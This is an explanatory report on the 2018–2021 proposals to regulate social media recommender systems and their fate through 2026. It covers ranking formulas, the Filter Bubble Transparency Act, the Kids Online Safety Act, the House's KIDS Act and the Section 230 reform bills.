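# What Became of the 2018 to 2021 Proposals to Regulate Recommender Systems

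## What was proposed between 2018 and 2021, and why then?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the posts, videos or products a person sees online, as on Facebook's News Feed, the YouTube homepage and TikTok's For You page. Between 2018 and 2021, members of the US Congress, officials in Europe and some scholars proposed regulating these systems, and most of their proposals were of four kinds. Some would have made platforms disclose how they rank and offer users a feed without personalised ranking. Others would have let users choose software from outside companies, which advocates called middleware, to do the ranking. Researchers wanted a legal right to study platform data. Dozens of bills would have narrowed Section 230, the 1996 US provision that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. The European Commission published its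 own draft law in December 2020.

### How a recommender system works

Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, reconstructed the common design of recommenders from company blog posts, papers by platform engineers and leaked documents. A platform starts with every item it could show, and automated filters remove those that break its rules. Candidate generation, a fast step that takes little computation, then cuts the remaining items from potentially millions to about 500 that the user might want. On services built around following people, most candidates are new posts from the people the user follows. On other services, a small model picks candidates from the whole pool. Many feeds mix the two. Twitter, for example, reported in 2023 that on average half the posts in its For You timeline came from accounts the user did not follow.

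Ranking comes next. Machine-learning models, which engineers train on records of past behaviour, estimate how likely this user is to like, comment on or share each candidate. Engineers call such actions engagement. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by score:

score = (weight on likes × chance of a like) + (weight on comments × chance of a comment) + (weight on shares × chance of a share)

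Real formulas have more terms, including penalties for posts that a filter has flagged as low quality. In the last step, re-ranking, the platform adjusts the sorted list for other purposes, such as variety. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) gives a commercial reason for re-ranking, which is that a monotonous feed may hold a user's attention today but tire them over the long term.

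*Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains why platforms optimize for engagement rather than something closer to what people value. A company has no good way to connect a single post with its long-term goals, but it learns immediately whether the user clicked, so it uses engagement as a proxy. Engagement also brings in revenue, since people who stay longer see more advertisements and leave more data for targeting them. The order of posts matters a great deal because few people reach the end of their feeds. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in theirs.

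To see how much the weights matter, suppose a platform ranks three posts for one user and counts only likes (worth 1 each) and comments.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment is worth 1 | Score if a comment is worth 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a friend's dog | 30% | 1% | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Local news report | 20% | 2% | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| Provocative political post | 5% | 6% | 0.11 | 1.85 |

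When a comment is worth the same as a like, the dog post ranks first and the political post last. When a comment is worth 30 likes, the order reverses. The political post overtakes the news report once a comment counts for more than 3.75 likes, and overtakes the dog post at 5. The posts and the user's tastes stay the same throughout, and angry comments count as much as kind ones.

In 2018, Facebook gave 30 points to a "significant" comment, five to a reaction emoji and one to a like, according to internal documents reported by Hagey and Horwitz (2021) in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*.

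### The events that put ranking on the agenda

In January 2018 Mosseri (2018), Facebook's head of News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that ranking would now favour posts that start conversations between people. The announcement left out the point values and the company's worry that users were commenting and sharing less. According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, staff built the first version in just over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and they counted interactions between strangers at 0.3 of their value. Almost nobody outside the company could have challenged these choices, because the details did not come out for more than three years.

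Legislators took up the regulation of ranking after scandals that were mainly about other issues. In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality-quiz app. The affair concerned privacy more than feeds, but it brought Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, before Congress and made the profiling of users a political issue. In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. Copies spread faster than platforms could delete them. On 6 January 2021 supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *State of Social Media Regulation* (2021) described social media as a planning ground for the attack and noted that Facebook had rejected its own Oversight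 Board's recommendation to study how its policies had contributed.

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, provided the evidence about ranking itself in autumn 2021. Before leaving the company in May, she had collected a large set of reports and memos from its internal staff network (Hao, 2021, *Frances Haugen says Facebook's algorithms are dangerous. Here's why*). The Wall Street Journal first published stories based on these documents, followed by a consortium of 17 news organisations. Haugen testified to a Senate subcommittee on 5 October and to a House subcommittee on 1 December.

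The memos showed that Facebook's data scientists had warned that the 2018 formula rewarded outrage. One party in Poland told the company that the change had led it to move from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. The chief executive of BuzzFeed, an online publisher, complained that his most divisive items spread furthest. Both had an interest in blaming the formula, because the party was explaining away its own choice and the publisher was losing traffic. The company's internal tests are better evidence. Hagey and Horwitz describe a part of the formula that boosted posts predicted to draw comments or shares from people further down a chain of reshares. When staff reduced that boost for civic and health posts, less false content spread. Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020, but Zuckerberg declined to extend it widely if doing so would materially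 reduce engagement. Later that year the company planned to cut the value of the "angry" reaction to zero.

Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. That is a fair answer to the charge that the feed is to blame for polarisation as a whole, but the documents support the narrower claim that particular weights gave particular kinds of post more reach and that the company knew it.

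The legislative wave began before Haugen's disclosures. Consumer Reports' *CR's Section 230 2020 Legislative Round-Up* counts 23 bills to change Section 230 introduced in Congress in 2020 alone. Her documents later provided proof, from inside the largest platform, of what many of those bills' sponsors already suspected.

### Four families of proposal

Disclosure and opt-out bills addressed hidden influence. A person scrolling a feed cannot tell that software has ordered it using a profile of them, or what that software favours. The bills called for notice and a non-profiling option, a version of the feed that uses no data about the individual. Supporters expected that some users would switch and that the possibility of switching would discipline the platforms. That would work only if people used the option and the alternative was better, and Narayanan points out that posts can go viral through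 reshares alone, without any ranking software. Disclosure is also limited, because someone who knew from the table above that comments were worth 30 still could not work out the order without the platform's predictions for each user.

Middleware was proposed as an answer to concentrated power. In 2020, a Stanford University working group that included the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that the danger was that a few companies decided what billions of people see, regardless of what they chose to show. Under its plan, platforms would still host posts and connections, but each user would choose among competing outside firms to filter and rank them. No government would have to decide what a good feed looks like. But the outside firms would need a technical connection to the platform and, for many purposes, the user's data, and Cambridge Analytica had recently shown how an outside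 party could misuse Facebook data.

Proposals for researcher data access were meant to address outsiders' ignorance of what platforms do. Platforms constantly run experiments on their own users, but outsiders see only what a company publishes or an employee leaks. Consumer Reports cited Facebook's attempt, shortly before the 2020 election, to shut down a New York University project on political advertising. Facebook gave privacy as its reason. A right of access would not change feeds directly, but its advocates hoped that independent findings would give regulators, courts and the press something to act on. They also hoped that companies would behave differently if they expected outsiders to check.

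The Section 230 bills that dealt with ranking rested on the argument that a platform has little financial reason to stop spreading harmful material if it profits from doing so and nobody can sue it. The Benton Institute's *Facebook Hearing* reported that Haugen made this case to the Senate in October 2021, saying that platforms cannot fully control what users write but have "100 percent control over their algorithms". Under the Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act, which two House Democrats introduced in 2020, a platform with more than 50 million users would lose its immunity in certain civil rights and terrorism cases if its software had recommended or amplified the material at issue. It would keep the immunity if it sorted posts in some obvious way, such as by date, or if the user had searched for them.

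Drafting such a rule is hard because every feed has some order and any order favours something. Jonathan Stray, a co-author of the account of recommenders above, told the House subcommittee in December 2021 that he agreed with liability in principle but that nobody had found the right terms. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Algorithm accountability is easier said than done* (2021) quotes him asking, "What's amplification, what's enhancement, what's personalization, what's recommendation?"

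### Section 230, and what each party wanted from it

Two trial-court rulings in the early 1990s had suggested that an online service could be liable for its users' defamatory posts if it moderated at all, so not moderating looked safer. Representatives Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, drafted Section 230 in response. Subsection (c)(1) bars courts from treating a service, or a user, as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a neighbour posts a damaging lie about you on Facebook, you can sue the neighbour but not Facebook. Subsection (c)(2) protects a service that in good faith removes material it considers objectionable, even if the material is lawful.

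Neither protection reaches federal criminal law or intellectual property, and in 2018 Congress added an exception for certain sex-trafficking claims. Otherwise courts have read the section broadly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), most courts had by then held that (c)(1) also covers "neutral" algorithms, those that treat the disputed content much like any other. Without the immunity, a plaintiff would still have to show that the platform had broken some other law, and the platform could still argue that the First Amendment protects its choices about what to carry. But the platform would lose a quick and fairly certain way to have the case dismissed.

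Politicians who agreed that Section 230 had to change could want opposite results. Democratic bills mostly sought to weaken (c)(1), which would expose platforms to lawsuits over what they leave up and so give them reason to remove more. Most Republican bills sought to weaken (c)(2), on the argument that platforms silenced conservatives. That would expose platforms to lawsuits over what they take down, giving them reason to remove less. In May 2020 President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to seek a narrower reading of the immunity. Joe Biden, before he became president, had called for revoking it outright.

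The parties also objected to Facebook's feed for different reasons. In June 2018 the chair of the Republican National Committee, the House majority leader and Trump's former digital director met Facebook executives to complain about its ranking changes. The digital director regarded the changes as a cover for reducing the spread of conservative videos. In 2021 Democrats saw Facebook's 2018 formula as proof that the company rewarded outrage.

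The parties were not completely divided. Senators from both sponsored the EARN IT Act, on child sexual abuse material, and the PACT Act, which set out duties for handling complaints about posts. Some Republican bills would have forced platforms to remove more of certain content, such as cyber-bullying, while keeping more political speech.

### How a bill becomes law, and how most die

Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill. It goes to a committee in the member's chamber, the House or the Senate, and the committee's chair decides whether to take it up. The chair may hold a hearing, where witnesses speak, and then a markup, where members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. In the House, the majority party's leaders largely control what comes to the floor. In the Senate, opponents can prolong debate, so a contested bill usually needs 60 of the 100 votes to reach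 a final vote. Both chambers must approve identical text. The president may then sign or veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

All of this has to happen within one two-year Congress, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) explains. A bill still unfinished when the Congress ends dies, and its sponsor must reintroduce it in the next one. The proposals of 2018 to 2021 spanned three Congresses, the last of which ended in January 2023.

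Most bills do not become law. Volden and Wiseman (2024), in *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate*, followed Senate bills that had got past the committee stage, already a select group of about 550 in each Congress. In the Congress of 2021 to 2023, 29% of them became law on their own. Another 18% became law because members added their text to a larger package, up from 7% four years earlier. More than half of the bills the House passed died in Senate committees without a hearing. The failure of a single bill on recommender systems is therefore weak evidence that anyone defeated it, and its text may have passed as part of another bill.

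The rest of this report therefore uses three words with fixed meanings. A proposal has *passed* if it became binding law somewhere, as a separate act or part of a larger one, even if a court later blocked it. A vote in one chamber does not count. It has *stalled* if no legislature enacted it, however many times its sponsors reintroduced it. It has *changed* if its aim or method survived in another form, such as a law that covers only children, a court ruling, or a setting that a company introduced voluntarily. Two proposals based on the same idea can have different outcomes, with one stalling in Washington and the other passing in Brussels.

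## What became of the US bills to disclose ranking and let users switch it off?

The best-known disclosure and opt-out proposal, the Filter Bubble Transparency Act, has been before Congress since November 2019 and is still not law. The Senate passed it in July 2024 as part of a bill on children's online safety, but the House never voted on that bill. In August 2026, a Senate committee approved it as part of a new version of that bill. By then the House had passed its own package, which offers a similar switch only to users under 17.

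### What the Filter Bubble Transparency Act would require

John Thune, a Republican senator from South Dakota, introduced the bill with two other Republicans, Jerry Moran and Marsha Blackburn, and two Democrats, Richard Blumenthal and Mark Warner. Its title comes from the writer Eli Pariser's term "filter bubble", the selective picture of the world that personalisation gives each user. Thune presented the bill as a way to inform consumers, arguing that free markets need consumers who understand how platforms use personal data to influence them (Office of Sen. John Thune, *Thune, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Increase Internet Platform Transparency*, 2019). Republicans could support that without asking the government to decide what platforms should show.

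The definitions are clearest in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Filter Bubble Transparency Act* (2021), a draft that Hendrix (2021), in *Document*, described as nearly identical to the Senate bill. "User-specific data" means information about a person or device that may not be true of every person or device. An "opaque algorithm" is a ranking system that relies, wholly or partly, on user-specific data that the user did not expressly provide for that purpose. An "input-transparent algorithm" uses no user-specific data except what the user expressly provided for that purpose. Search terms, filters, saved preferences, current location and the accounts a person follows all count as expressly provided. The category excludes browsing history, past locations, purchases, interactions with the device and any inference about the user, even one that the platform draws from search terms the user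 typed.

Both labels depend on the data a ranking uses and have little to do with secrecy. If Facebook had published its 2018 point values, its News Feed would still have run on an opaque algorithm, because the formula used predictions of how each user would react. A feed with a secret formula would count as input-transparent as long as the formula did not depend on who the user was.

For the three posts in the table above, the second version of the feed could not use the chances of a like or a comment, because those are inferences about one person. It could show the posts in date order, or rank them by total comments from all users, which might well put the provocative political post first again. In 2019 Blackburn described the alternative as seeing content "in the order it was posted", but the text does not require that.

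The first time users encountered an opaque algorithm, they would see a notice that the platform selects content by drawing inferences from their data. They could dismiss this notice permanently. An icon would then appear wherever the algorithm was used, and selecting it would switch to the other version. Thune's office compared this to Twitter's "sparkle icon", which already let people switch between a personalised and a chronological timeline, so the bill would have made an existing Twitter feature compulsory. A service like TikTok, whose main feed does not depend on whom the user follows, would have had to offer something quite different, such as videos from followed accounts or one list for everybody.

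The bill also covered search. A company that licensed its index of web pages to a smaller search engine would have had to supply its non-personalised ranking as well, at no extra cost and with no loss of quality. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would have enforced the bill, starting a year after enactment.

The size test covers more companies than summaries of it suggest. The House text exempts a platform only if its owner has no more than 500 employees, averages less than $50 million a year in gross receipts, and handles the personal data of fewer than a million people a year. An app with 30 staff, little revenue and two million users would therefore have to build the second feed. Axios' *New bipartisan bill takes aim at algorithms* listed the conditions as if meeting any one were enough for an exemption. Thune's office described the bill as covering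 platforms that exceed both the user and the revenue figures. Under either description, the app would be exempt.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, pointed out early on that the bill required a notice but did not make companies reveal their algorithms. A later version went a little further. It would require detailed information about how the algorithm operates and forbid platforms to discriminate against people who switch, according to AGORA's *Kids Online Safety Act, Sec. 13 ("Filter Bubble Transparency")* (2023), an entry in a database of AI legislation.

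### Seven years inside other bills

Thune's bill has been put forward mostly as part of larger bills. In September 2020 he and three other Republicans, led by the Commerce Committee's chairman, Roger Wicker, included its text in the SAFE DATA Act, a general privacy bill. PubKGroup's *Senate Commerce Republicans Introduce Comprehensive Privacy Bill* lists it among the main additions to Wicker's 2019 draft. The SAFE DATA Act had no Democratic sponsor and lapsed when the Congress ended in January 2021.

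Thune reintroduced the bill in June 2021. Four House members, two from each party, introduced a House version in November, a month after Frances Haugen told Thune at a Senate hearing that engagement-based ranking could be dangerous. Two of them, Republican Ken Buck and Democrat David Cicilline, had already worked together to get six antitrust bills through the House Judiciary Committee. Despite this support and publicity, the bill got no further than a subcommittee, according to LegiScan's *Filter Bubble Transparency Act* (2021).

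Thune's bill made more progress as part of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), first introduced in 2022 by Blackburn and Blumenthal, who had both sponsored his bill from the start. KOSA would require platforms to protect minors from certain harms, and from 2023 it also contained the filter-bubble provisions. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the combined bill unanimously in July 2023. Axios (2023) reported that it still needed some of the Senate's limited floor time and that a number of senators wanted changes first. The full Senate passed it 91 to 3 on 30 July 2024. *Thune Applauds Senate Passage of His Big Tech Transparency Bill* (Office of Sen. John Thune, 2024) expressed hope that the House would take it up "in short order". The House did not, and the bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

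Blackburn and Blumenthal tried again in May 2025 with the *Kids Online Safety Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), whose co-sponsors include Thune, by then the majority leader, and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader. On 5 August 2026 the Commerce Committee approved an amended version by voice vote. The Office of Sen. John Thune confirmed in *Thune’s Big Tech Algorithm Transparency Bill Unanimously Approved by Committee* (2026) that this version included his bill. A voice vote leaves no list of names, so "unanimously" in the title means that nobody openly dissented. At least one member, the Democrat Edward Markey, voiced concerns the same day.

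The Filter Bubble Transparency Act has therefore won votes only as part of larger legislation. Many bills become law that way, as Volden and Wiseman's figures showed, but they also fail if the larger bill fails. The main dispute over KOSA concerns a different clause.

### What the House passed in June 2026

House Republicans at first drafted a rule much like Thune's, for minors only. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Algorithmic Transparency and Choice Act* (2025), users under 18 would start with an input-transparent feed and could switch to the personalised one. Platforms would also have to state in their terms what their ranking was designed to optimise, such as time spent, and roughly how much each quantity counted. Under this rule, Facebook would have had to tell its teenage users in 2018 that comments counted far more than likes. But the draft exempted trade secrets and confidential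 business information from disclosure, and a company could have tried to claim that its weights qualified.

A House subcommittee advanced this bill in December 2025, but the Office of Rep. Guthrie's *H.R. 7757, The Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act Section-by-Section* does not list it among the measures in the final package. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, negotiated that package with Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat. The House passed the package on 29 June 2026 by 267 votes to 117. Guthrie had brought it up under a fast procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting, so it received 11 more votes than the 256 it needed.

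The text, in the Congressional Record (2026), would require platforms to let users opt out of personalised recommendations or limit the types of content recommended to them, if the platform knows, or should know, that they are under 17. Platforms could not design their interfaces to obscure these options. An independent auditor would examine each platform every year, and the platform would have to publish how often minors used the safeguards and how long they spent on the service.

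| | Filter Bubble Transparency Act (House text, 2021) | Algorithmic Transparency and Choice Act (House draft, 2025) | KIDS Act (passed by the House, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the switch | All users | Users under 18 | Users under 17 |
| Feed at the start | The platform's choice | Not personalised | The "most protective" setting |
| What users learn about ranking | That it uses inferences about them | Also what it optimises, and roughly in what proportions | How to find the safeguards |
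| Effect on state laws | None stated | Overrides those on the same subject | Leaves stronger ones in force |

Two points in the 2026 text are uncertain. The bill requires each safeguard to start at the level most protective of privacy and safety, but it doesn't state that a minor's feed must start out non-personalised. The sponsor's summary, the Office of Rep. Guthrie's *H.R. 7757, The Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act*, lists a ban on defaulting to personalised recommendations, but a platform could argue that a personalised feed with harmful videos filtered out is the safer setting. It is also unclear what kind of feed remains after a teenager opts out. Thune's bill expressly allowed the second feed to use the accounts a person follows, but the House definition excepts only systems that rely solely on language, city or town, or age. If a list of followed accounts counts as personal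 information, a literal reading would rule out a feed built from that list.

### Why the House left out the duty of care

The Senate's KOSA would impose a duty of care on the design of platforms, requiring companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. It counts personalised recommendation as a design feature, so a company that gave every teenager an opt-out could still break the law if its personalised feed kept steering those who didn't use it towards extreme dieting. This provision would regulate ranking more than any other in either bill, because it covers a feed's effects as well as the data behind it.

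The House package instead requires "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" to address four harms: severe threats of violence, sexual exploitation, the sale or use of drugs, alcohol and similar products, and financial harm from deception. Under its text, this requirement imposes no duty of care. The Senate version covers those harms as well as eating disorders, suicidal behaviour, compulsive use, and depression and anxiety related to that use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026).

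Much of the dispute comes from that difference in the lists. Selling drugs and sexually exploiting children are crimes, but posts that may worsen an eating disorder are usually lawful speech. In Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026), critics said a duty of care would lead platforms to remove large amounts of protected material to be safe. An industry source added that companies are more used to a "reasonable" standard and see a duty of care as less tested. NetChoice, a technology trade group, preferred the House bill but considered both bills unconstitutional.

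Supporters of the Senate bill think the House version would do harm. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor, argued in Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) that it would shield companies now facing lawsuits over harm to children. Senator Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, also feared that companies would use it to have cases dismissed. The bill's text only partly supports these concerns. It preserves state contract, tort and product liability law and allows states to protect minors more strongly. Its disclaimer of a duty of care applies only to the section on the four harms, though defence lawyers would probably still cite it as a sign of what Congress considers reasonable.

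The House and Senate were still deadlocked in autumn. In late September or early October, just before Congress left for the midterm campaign, Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass KOSA by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (9 October 2026) reported that members of both chambers treated the duty of care as a red line. Meanwhile, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, was pushing to add a ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which neither bill contained.

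Paul's objection only partly explains the delay. KOSA had 76 co-sponsors in June, more than the 60 votes that a contested bill needs, and they included the majority leader, who schedules the Senate's business. But a recorded vote would take up floor time and achieve little unless the House accepted the Senate's version. Both chambers have until 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, to agree on a text.

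### The disclosure bills that never reached a vote

Three other bills of the period addressed related problems, and none became law. Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke, all Democrats, introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in April 2019. The bill would have had the FTC require large companies to assess their high-risk automated systems for accuracy, bias and threats to privacy. Its wording was broad enough to cover some recommender systems, but companies would not have had to publish their assessments. When the sponsors reintroduced the bill in 2022, they limited it to "critical decisions" in areas such as hiring, credit, housing and health care, and added a public register of summary information. Those changes made it a stronger disclosure bill but largely took social media feeds out of its scope. The 2023 and 2025 versions kept the narrower focus.

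The Algorithmic Justice and Online Platform Transparency Act, which Markey and Representative Doris Matsui introduced in May 2021, dealt more directly with feeds. It would have required platforms to explain in plain language what kinds of algorithms they used and what personal data those algorithms drew on, keep records for the FTC, and publish yearly reports on content moderation. It would also have banned algorithms that discriminate by race, sex and other protected traits. The bill offered users more information than Thune's did, but no Republican joined in introducing it. Markey and Matsui tried again in 2023 without success.

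The DETOUR Act, which Warner and the Nebraska Republican Deb Fischer introduced in April 2019, would have barred platforms with more than 100 million users from designing interfaces that undermine people's choices in order to obtain their consent or data. It would also have required informed consent before a platform ran psychological experiments on its users. After the SAFE DATA Act failed, the sponsors reintroduced DETOUR in 2021 and 2023. The House's KIDS Act contains two similar rules, but they protect only minors. One forbids interfaces with the "purpose or substantial effect of obscuring, subverting, or impairing" a safeguard, which is nearly DETOUR's wording, and the other restricts market and product research.

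### From all users to children

In 2019 Thune and his co-sponsors spoke of "consumers", and the notice and switch were for everyone. By 2026 the House members promoting the idea spoke almost entirely about children. Haugen's documents helped cause this change because they included Instagram's own research on how the app made some teenage girls feel about their bodies. Parents whose children had died also lobbied for years, and two of them watched from the gallery as the House debated its package.

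Concern for children also gave the parties something to agree on. Republicans and Democrats wanted opposite things from platforms on adults' political speech, but few in either party would defend a feed that recommends drugs to a 14-year-old. The general bill never reached a floor vote as a standalone bill, while the children's bill won 91 votes in the Senate. The focus on children also led to stronger provisions. Thune's bill left everyone on the personalised feed until they chose otherwise, but the House package gives minors protective settings by default, lets state attorneys general sue alongside the FTC and requires yearly audits.

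Adults get no switch under the House package. Thune's provisions in the Senate bill still cover users of all ages, but their passage now depends on resolving a dispute over the duty of care. That duty has also drawn opposition that a plain switch would probably not have met. Some lawmakers warned in 2023 that KOSA could damage online communities that LGBTQ+ young people rely on. Markey said in August 2026 that the risk had grown because the FTC under President Trump was targeting transgender children (Office of Sen. Edward J. Markey, 2026). An agency that regards posts about gender identity as harmful to minors might press platforms to recommend fewer of them.

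Focusing on children does not settle the constitutional problem either. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) explains that courts are more lenient towards required disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial, and towards design rules that do not depend on what a post is about. Thune's notice and switch arguably fit these descriptions. A duty to prevent particular harms is harder to defend, since the harm often depends on what the posts contain. Protecting minors can justify more regulation, and the Supreme Court has upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites, but some courts have applied the strictest test to limits on minors' access to other platforms.

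A rule for minors also requires platforms to work out who is a minor. Both bills state that they do not require age verification, but the House package applies whenever a company "should have known" that a user was under 17. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, expects companies to respond by collecting identity documents, scanning faces or estimating age from behaviour, and adults would face the same checks. Thune's original bill avoided this problem because a platform that offers the switch to everyone does not need to know anyone's age. Several US states have since passed laws on children's feeds, while the European Union in 2022 required its largest platforms to offer users of every age an option that does not use profiling.

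## What became of the bills to change Section 230?

Congress has not amended Section 230 since 2018, when it added the exception for sex-trafficking claims. None of the 23 bills from 2020 became law, and the two bills aimed at recommendations never reached a committee vote. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to delete intimate images posted without the subject's consent, but it did not change Section 230. In early December 2026, Congress was preparing to vote on a defence bill that might let victims of child sexual abuse sue platforms.

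### Four ways to change the immunity

Most of the proposals used one of four mechanisms. The examples below come from Consumer Reports and Lawfare's *Section 230 Legislation Tracker*.

| Mechanism | Example | What it would change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal | Senator Richard Durbin's amendment to a fentanyl bill (2025) | Ends the immunity altogether | Not adopted |
| Carve-out for one kind of harm | EARN IT Act (2020) | Allows state prosecutions and civil suits over child sexual abuse material | Approved in committee, never law |
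| Immunity with conditions | PACT Act (2020) | Ends immunity for illegal content 24 hours after a notice | Lapsed, as did later versions |
| Limits on removing content | Online Freedom and Viewpoint Diversity Act (2020) | Deletes "otherwise objectionable" from the material that (c)(2) lets platforms remove | Lapsed |

Sponsors sometimes softened their bills between attempts. The 2020 version of the PACT Act, which John Thune wrote with the Democrat Brian Schatz, gave platforms 24 hours to act on illegal content, and the 2023 version gave them four days. Consumer Reports had warned that even rich companies would rather delete a disputed post than risk a lawsuit, and that they would deal first with complaints from people who could afford to sue.

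Congress had already made an exception to Section 230 for sex trafficking in 2018. Consumer Reports thought the exception had probably worsened the harm it was meant to reduce, and critics blamed it for the closure of websites that sex workers had used to screen clients. Its effects are still disputed, and Senator Elizabeth Warren's 2024 bill to have the health department study them lapsed.

President Trump's executive order of May 2020 could not amend the statute, so it directed the Commerce Department to ask the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telephone companies, to reinterpret Section 230. The commission never issued a rule, and President Biden revoked the order in May 2021.

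Members of Congress introduced bills to change Section 230 at a slower pace after 2020, but the success rate hardly improved. In October 2025, Lawfare's list for the current Congress had eleven measures, and the president had signed one of them, the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

### Two bills aimed at recommendations

The Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act, by the House Democrats Tom Malinowski and Anna Eshoo, would have withdrawn Section 230 immunity for only three kinds of lawsuit, and only when the recommended material was "directly relevant to the claim". The three were suits over conspiracies to deprive people of their civil rights, suits against anyone who knew of such a conspiracy and could have helped to prevent it but did nothing, and suits by Americans injured in acts of international terrorism.

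U.S. Congress' *Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act* (2021) lowered the size threshold from the earlier version's 50 million monthly users to 10 million. It also listed the simple orderings platforms could use without losing immunity, including sorting by number of views, which could still put provocative posts first.

Frank Pallone, who then chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and three other Democrats introduced the Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act on 15 October 2021, ten days after Frances Haugen's Senate testimony. It was much broader, because it did not depend on the kind of lawsuit. Under the text, U.S. Congress' *Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act of 2021* (2021), a platform would lose its (c)(1) immunity if two things were true:

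- It knew or should have known that it was making a personalised recommendation of the item, or it made the recommendation recklessly.
- The recommendation "materially contributed to a physical or severe emotional injury to any person".

The knowledge test is easier to meet than it sounds, because the company has to know only that it is recommending an item, not that the item is harmful. Any company that builds a personalised feed knows that the feed recommends things, though it could argue that the test requires knowledge about the particular item. The bill exempted services with five million monthly users or fewer, search results, and infrastructure such as web hosting.

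Neither bill created a new right to sue. Each would only have removed a defence.

### One case under four sets of rules

In a hypothetical case, Maya, who is 15, uses a video app with 80 million monthly users. One evening the app shows her a video about self-harm, and she watches it to the end. She has not searched for such videos and follows nobody who makes them, but the ranking model now predicts that she will watch more, and over two months the app shows her several hundred. She then cuts herself badly enough to need surgery. Her parents sue the company for negligence, arguing that a careful company would have noticed the pattern and stopped it.

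Under current law, the company would ask the judge to dismiss the case at the start under Section 230(c)(1). Most courts have applied that provision to recommendations, although some have recently allowed claims about a platform's own design to proceed. If the company succeeded, the parents would lose before seeing any of its internal documents.

The Dangerous Algorithms Act would not help people suing for negligence, which is not one of the three kinds of claim for which it would remove immunity. The company they sued would still be immune, whatever its software had done.

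The Malicious Algorithms Act would probably give Maya's parents the chance to argue their case and demand the company's records. The app is large enough, the recommendations were personalised, and the surgery was for a physical injury. The parents would have to show that the recommendations contributed materially to the injury, which the company would dispute by pointing to Maya's earlier history. They would still have to prove negligence under state law. The company could also raise the First Amendment, since most videos about self-harm are lawful speech.

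Senators John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced a different kind of bill in November 2025. *Assessing Section 230 Reform Proposals in the 119th Congress*, by the Washington advocacy group Public Knowledge, traces the bill to the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in Utah that autumn. The *Algorithm Accountability Act* (2025) would impose a duty of care on platforms with at least a million registered users. They would have to use reasonable care in designing, training, testing and running a personalised feed to prevent bodily injury or death that they could foresee and that the feed helped to cause.

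This bill would itself let Maya's parents sue in federal court for compensatory and punitive damages, and the app's terms of service could not force them into private arbitration. The case would depend on whether the company's staff had tested if the feed could lock a teenager into one subject, and whether they had acted on the result.

Small changes to the facts alter the outcome. "Open" in the table means that Section 230 would not stop the case, though the family could still lose.

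| What happened | Current law | Dangerous Algorithms Act | Malicious Algorithms Act | Algorithm Accountability Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya injures herself | Probably dismissed | Probably dismissed | Open | Open if the company was careless |
| She becomes severely depressed but has no physical injury | Probably dismissed | Probably dismissed | Open | Probably dismissed |
| She watches only the first results of her own search | Probably dismissed | Probably dismissed | Probably dismissed | Probably dismissed |
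| The app shows every user the same list of popular videos | Probably dismissed | Probably dismissed | Probably dismissed | Probably dismissed |

### The objections to amplification liability

Daphne Keller, a Stanford legal scholar and former Google lawyer, made the best-known case against these bills in *Amplification and Its Discontents* (2021). She argued that liability for amplifying a post has much in common with liability for hosting it, because somebody still has to decide which speech is unlawful and a company still has to guess that decision in advance.

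Companies that are unsure which videos could get them sued tend to restrict too many rather than too few. Suppose a filter flags 1,000 videos, ten of which would each lead to a lawsuit costing $1 million, and the platform earns $50 from recommending each video. Recommending them all would bring in $50,000 and cost $10 million, so a company that can't tell which ten are dangerous will stop recommending all 1,000, including the 990 that would have caused no trouble. These figures are invented, but the imbalance is realistic, because the platform gains little from any one video and a lawsuit is expensive.

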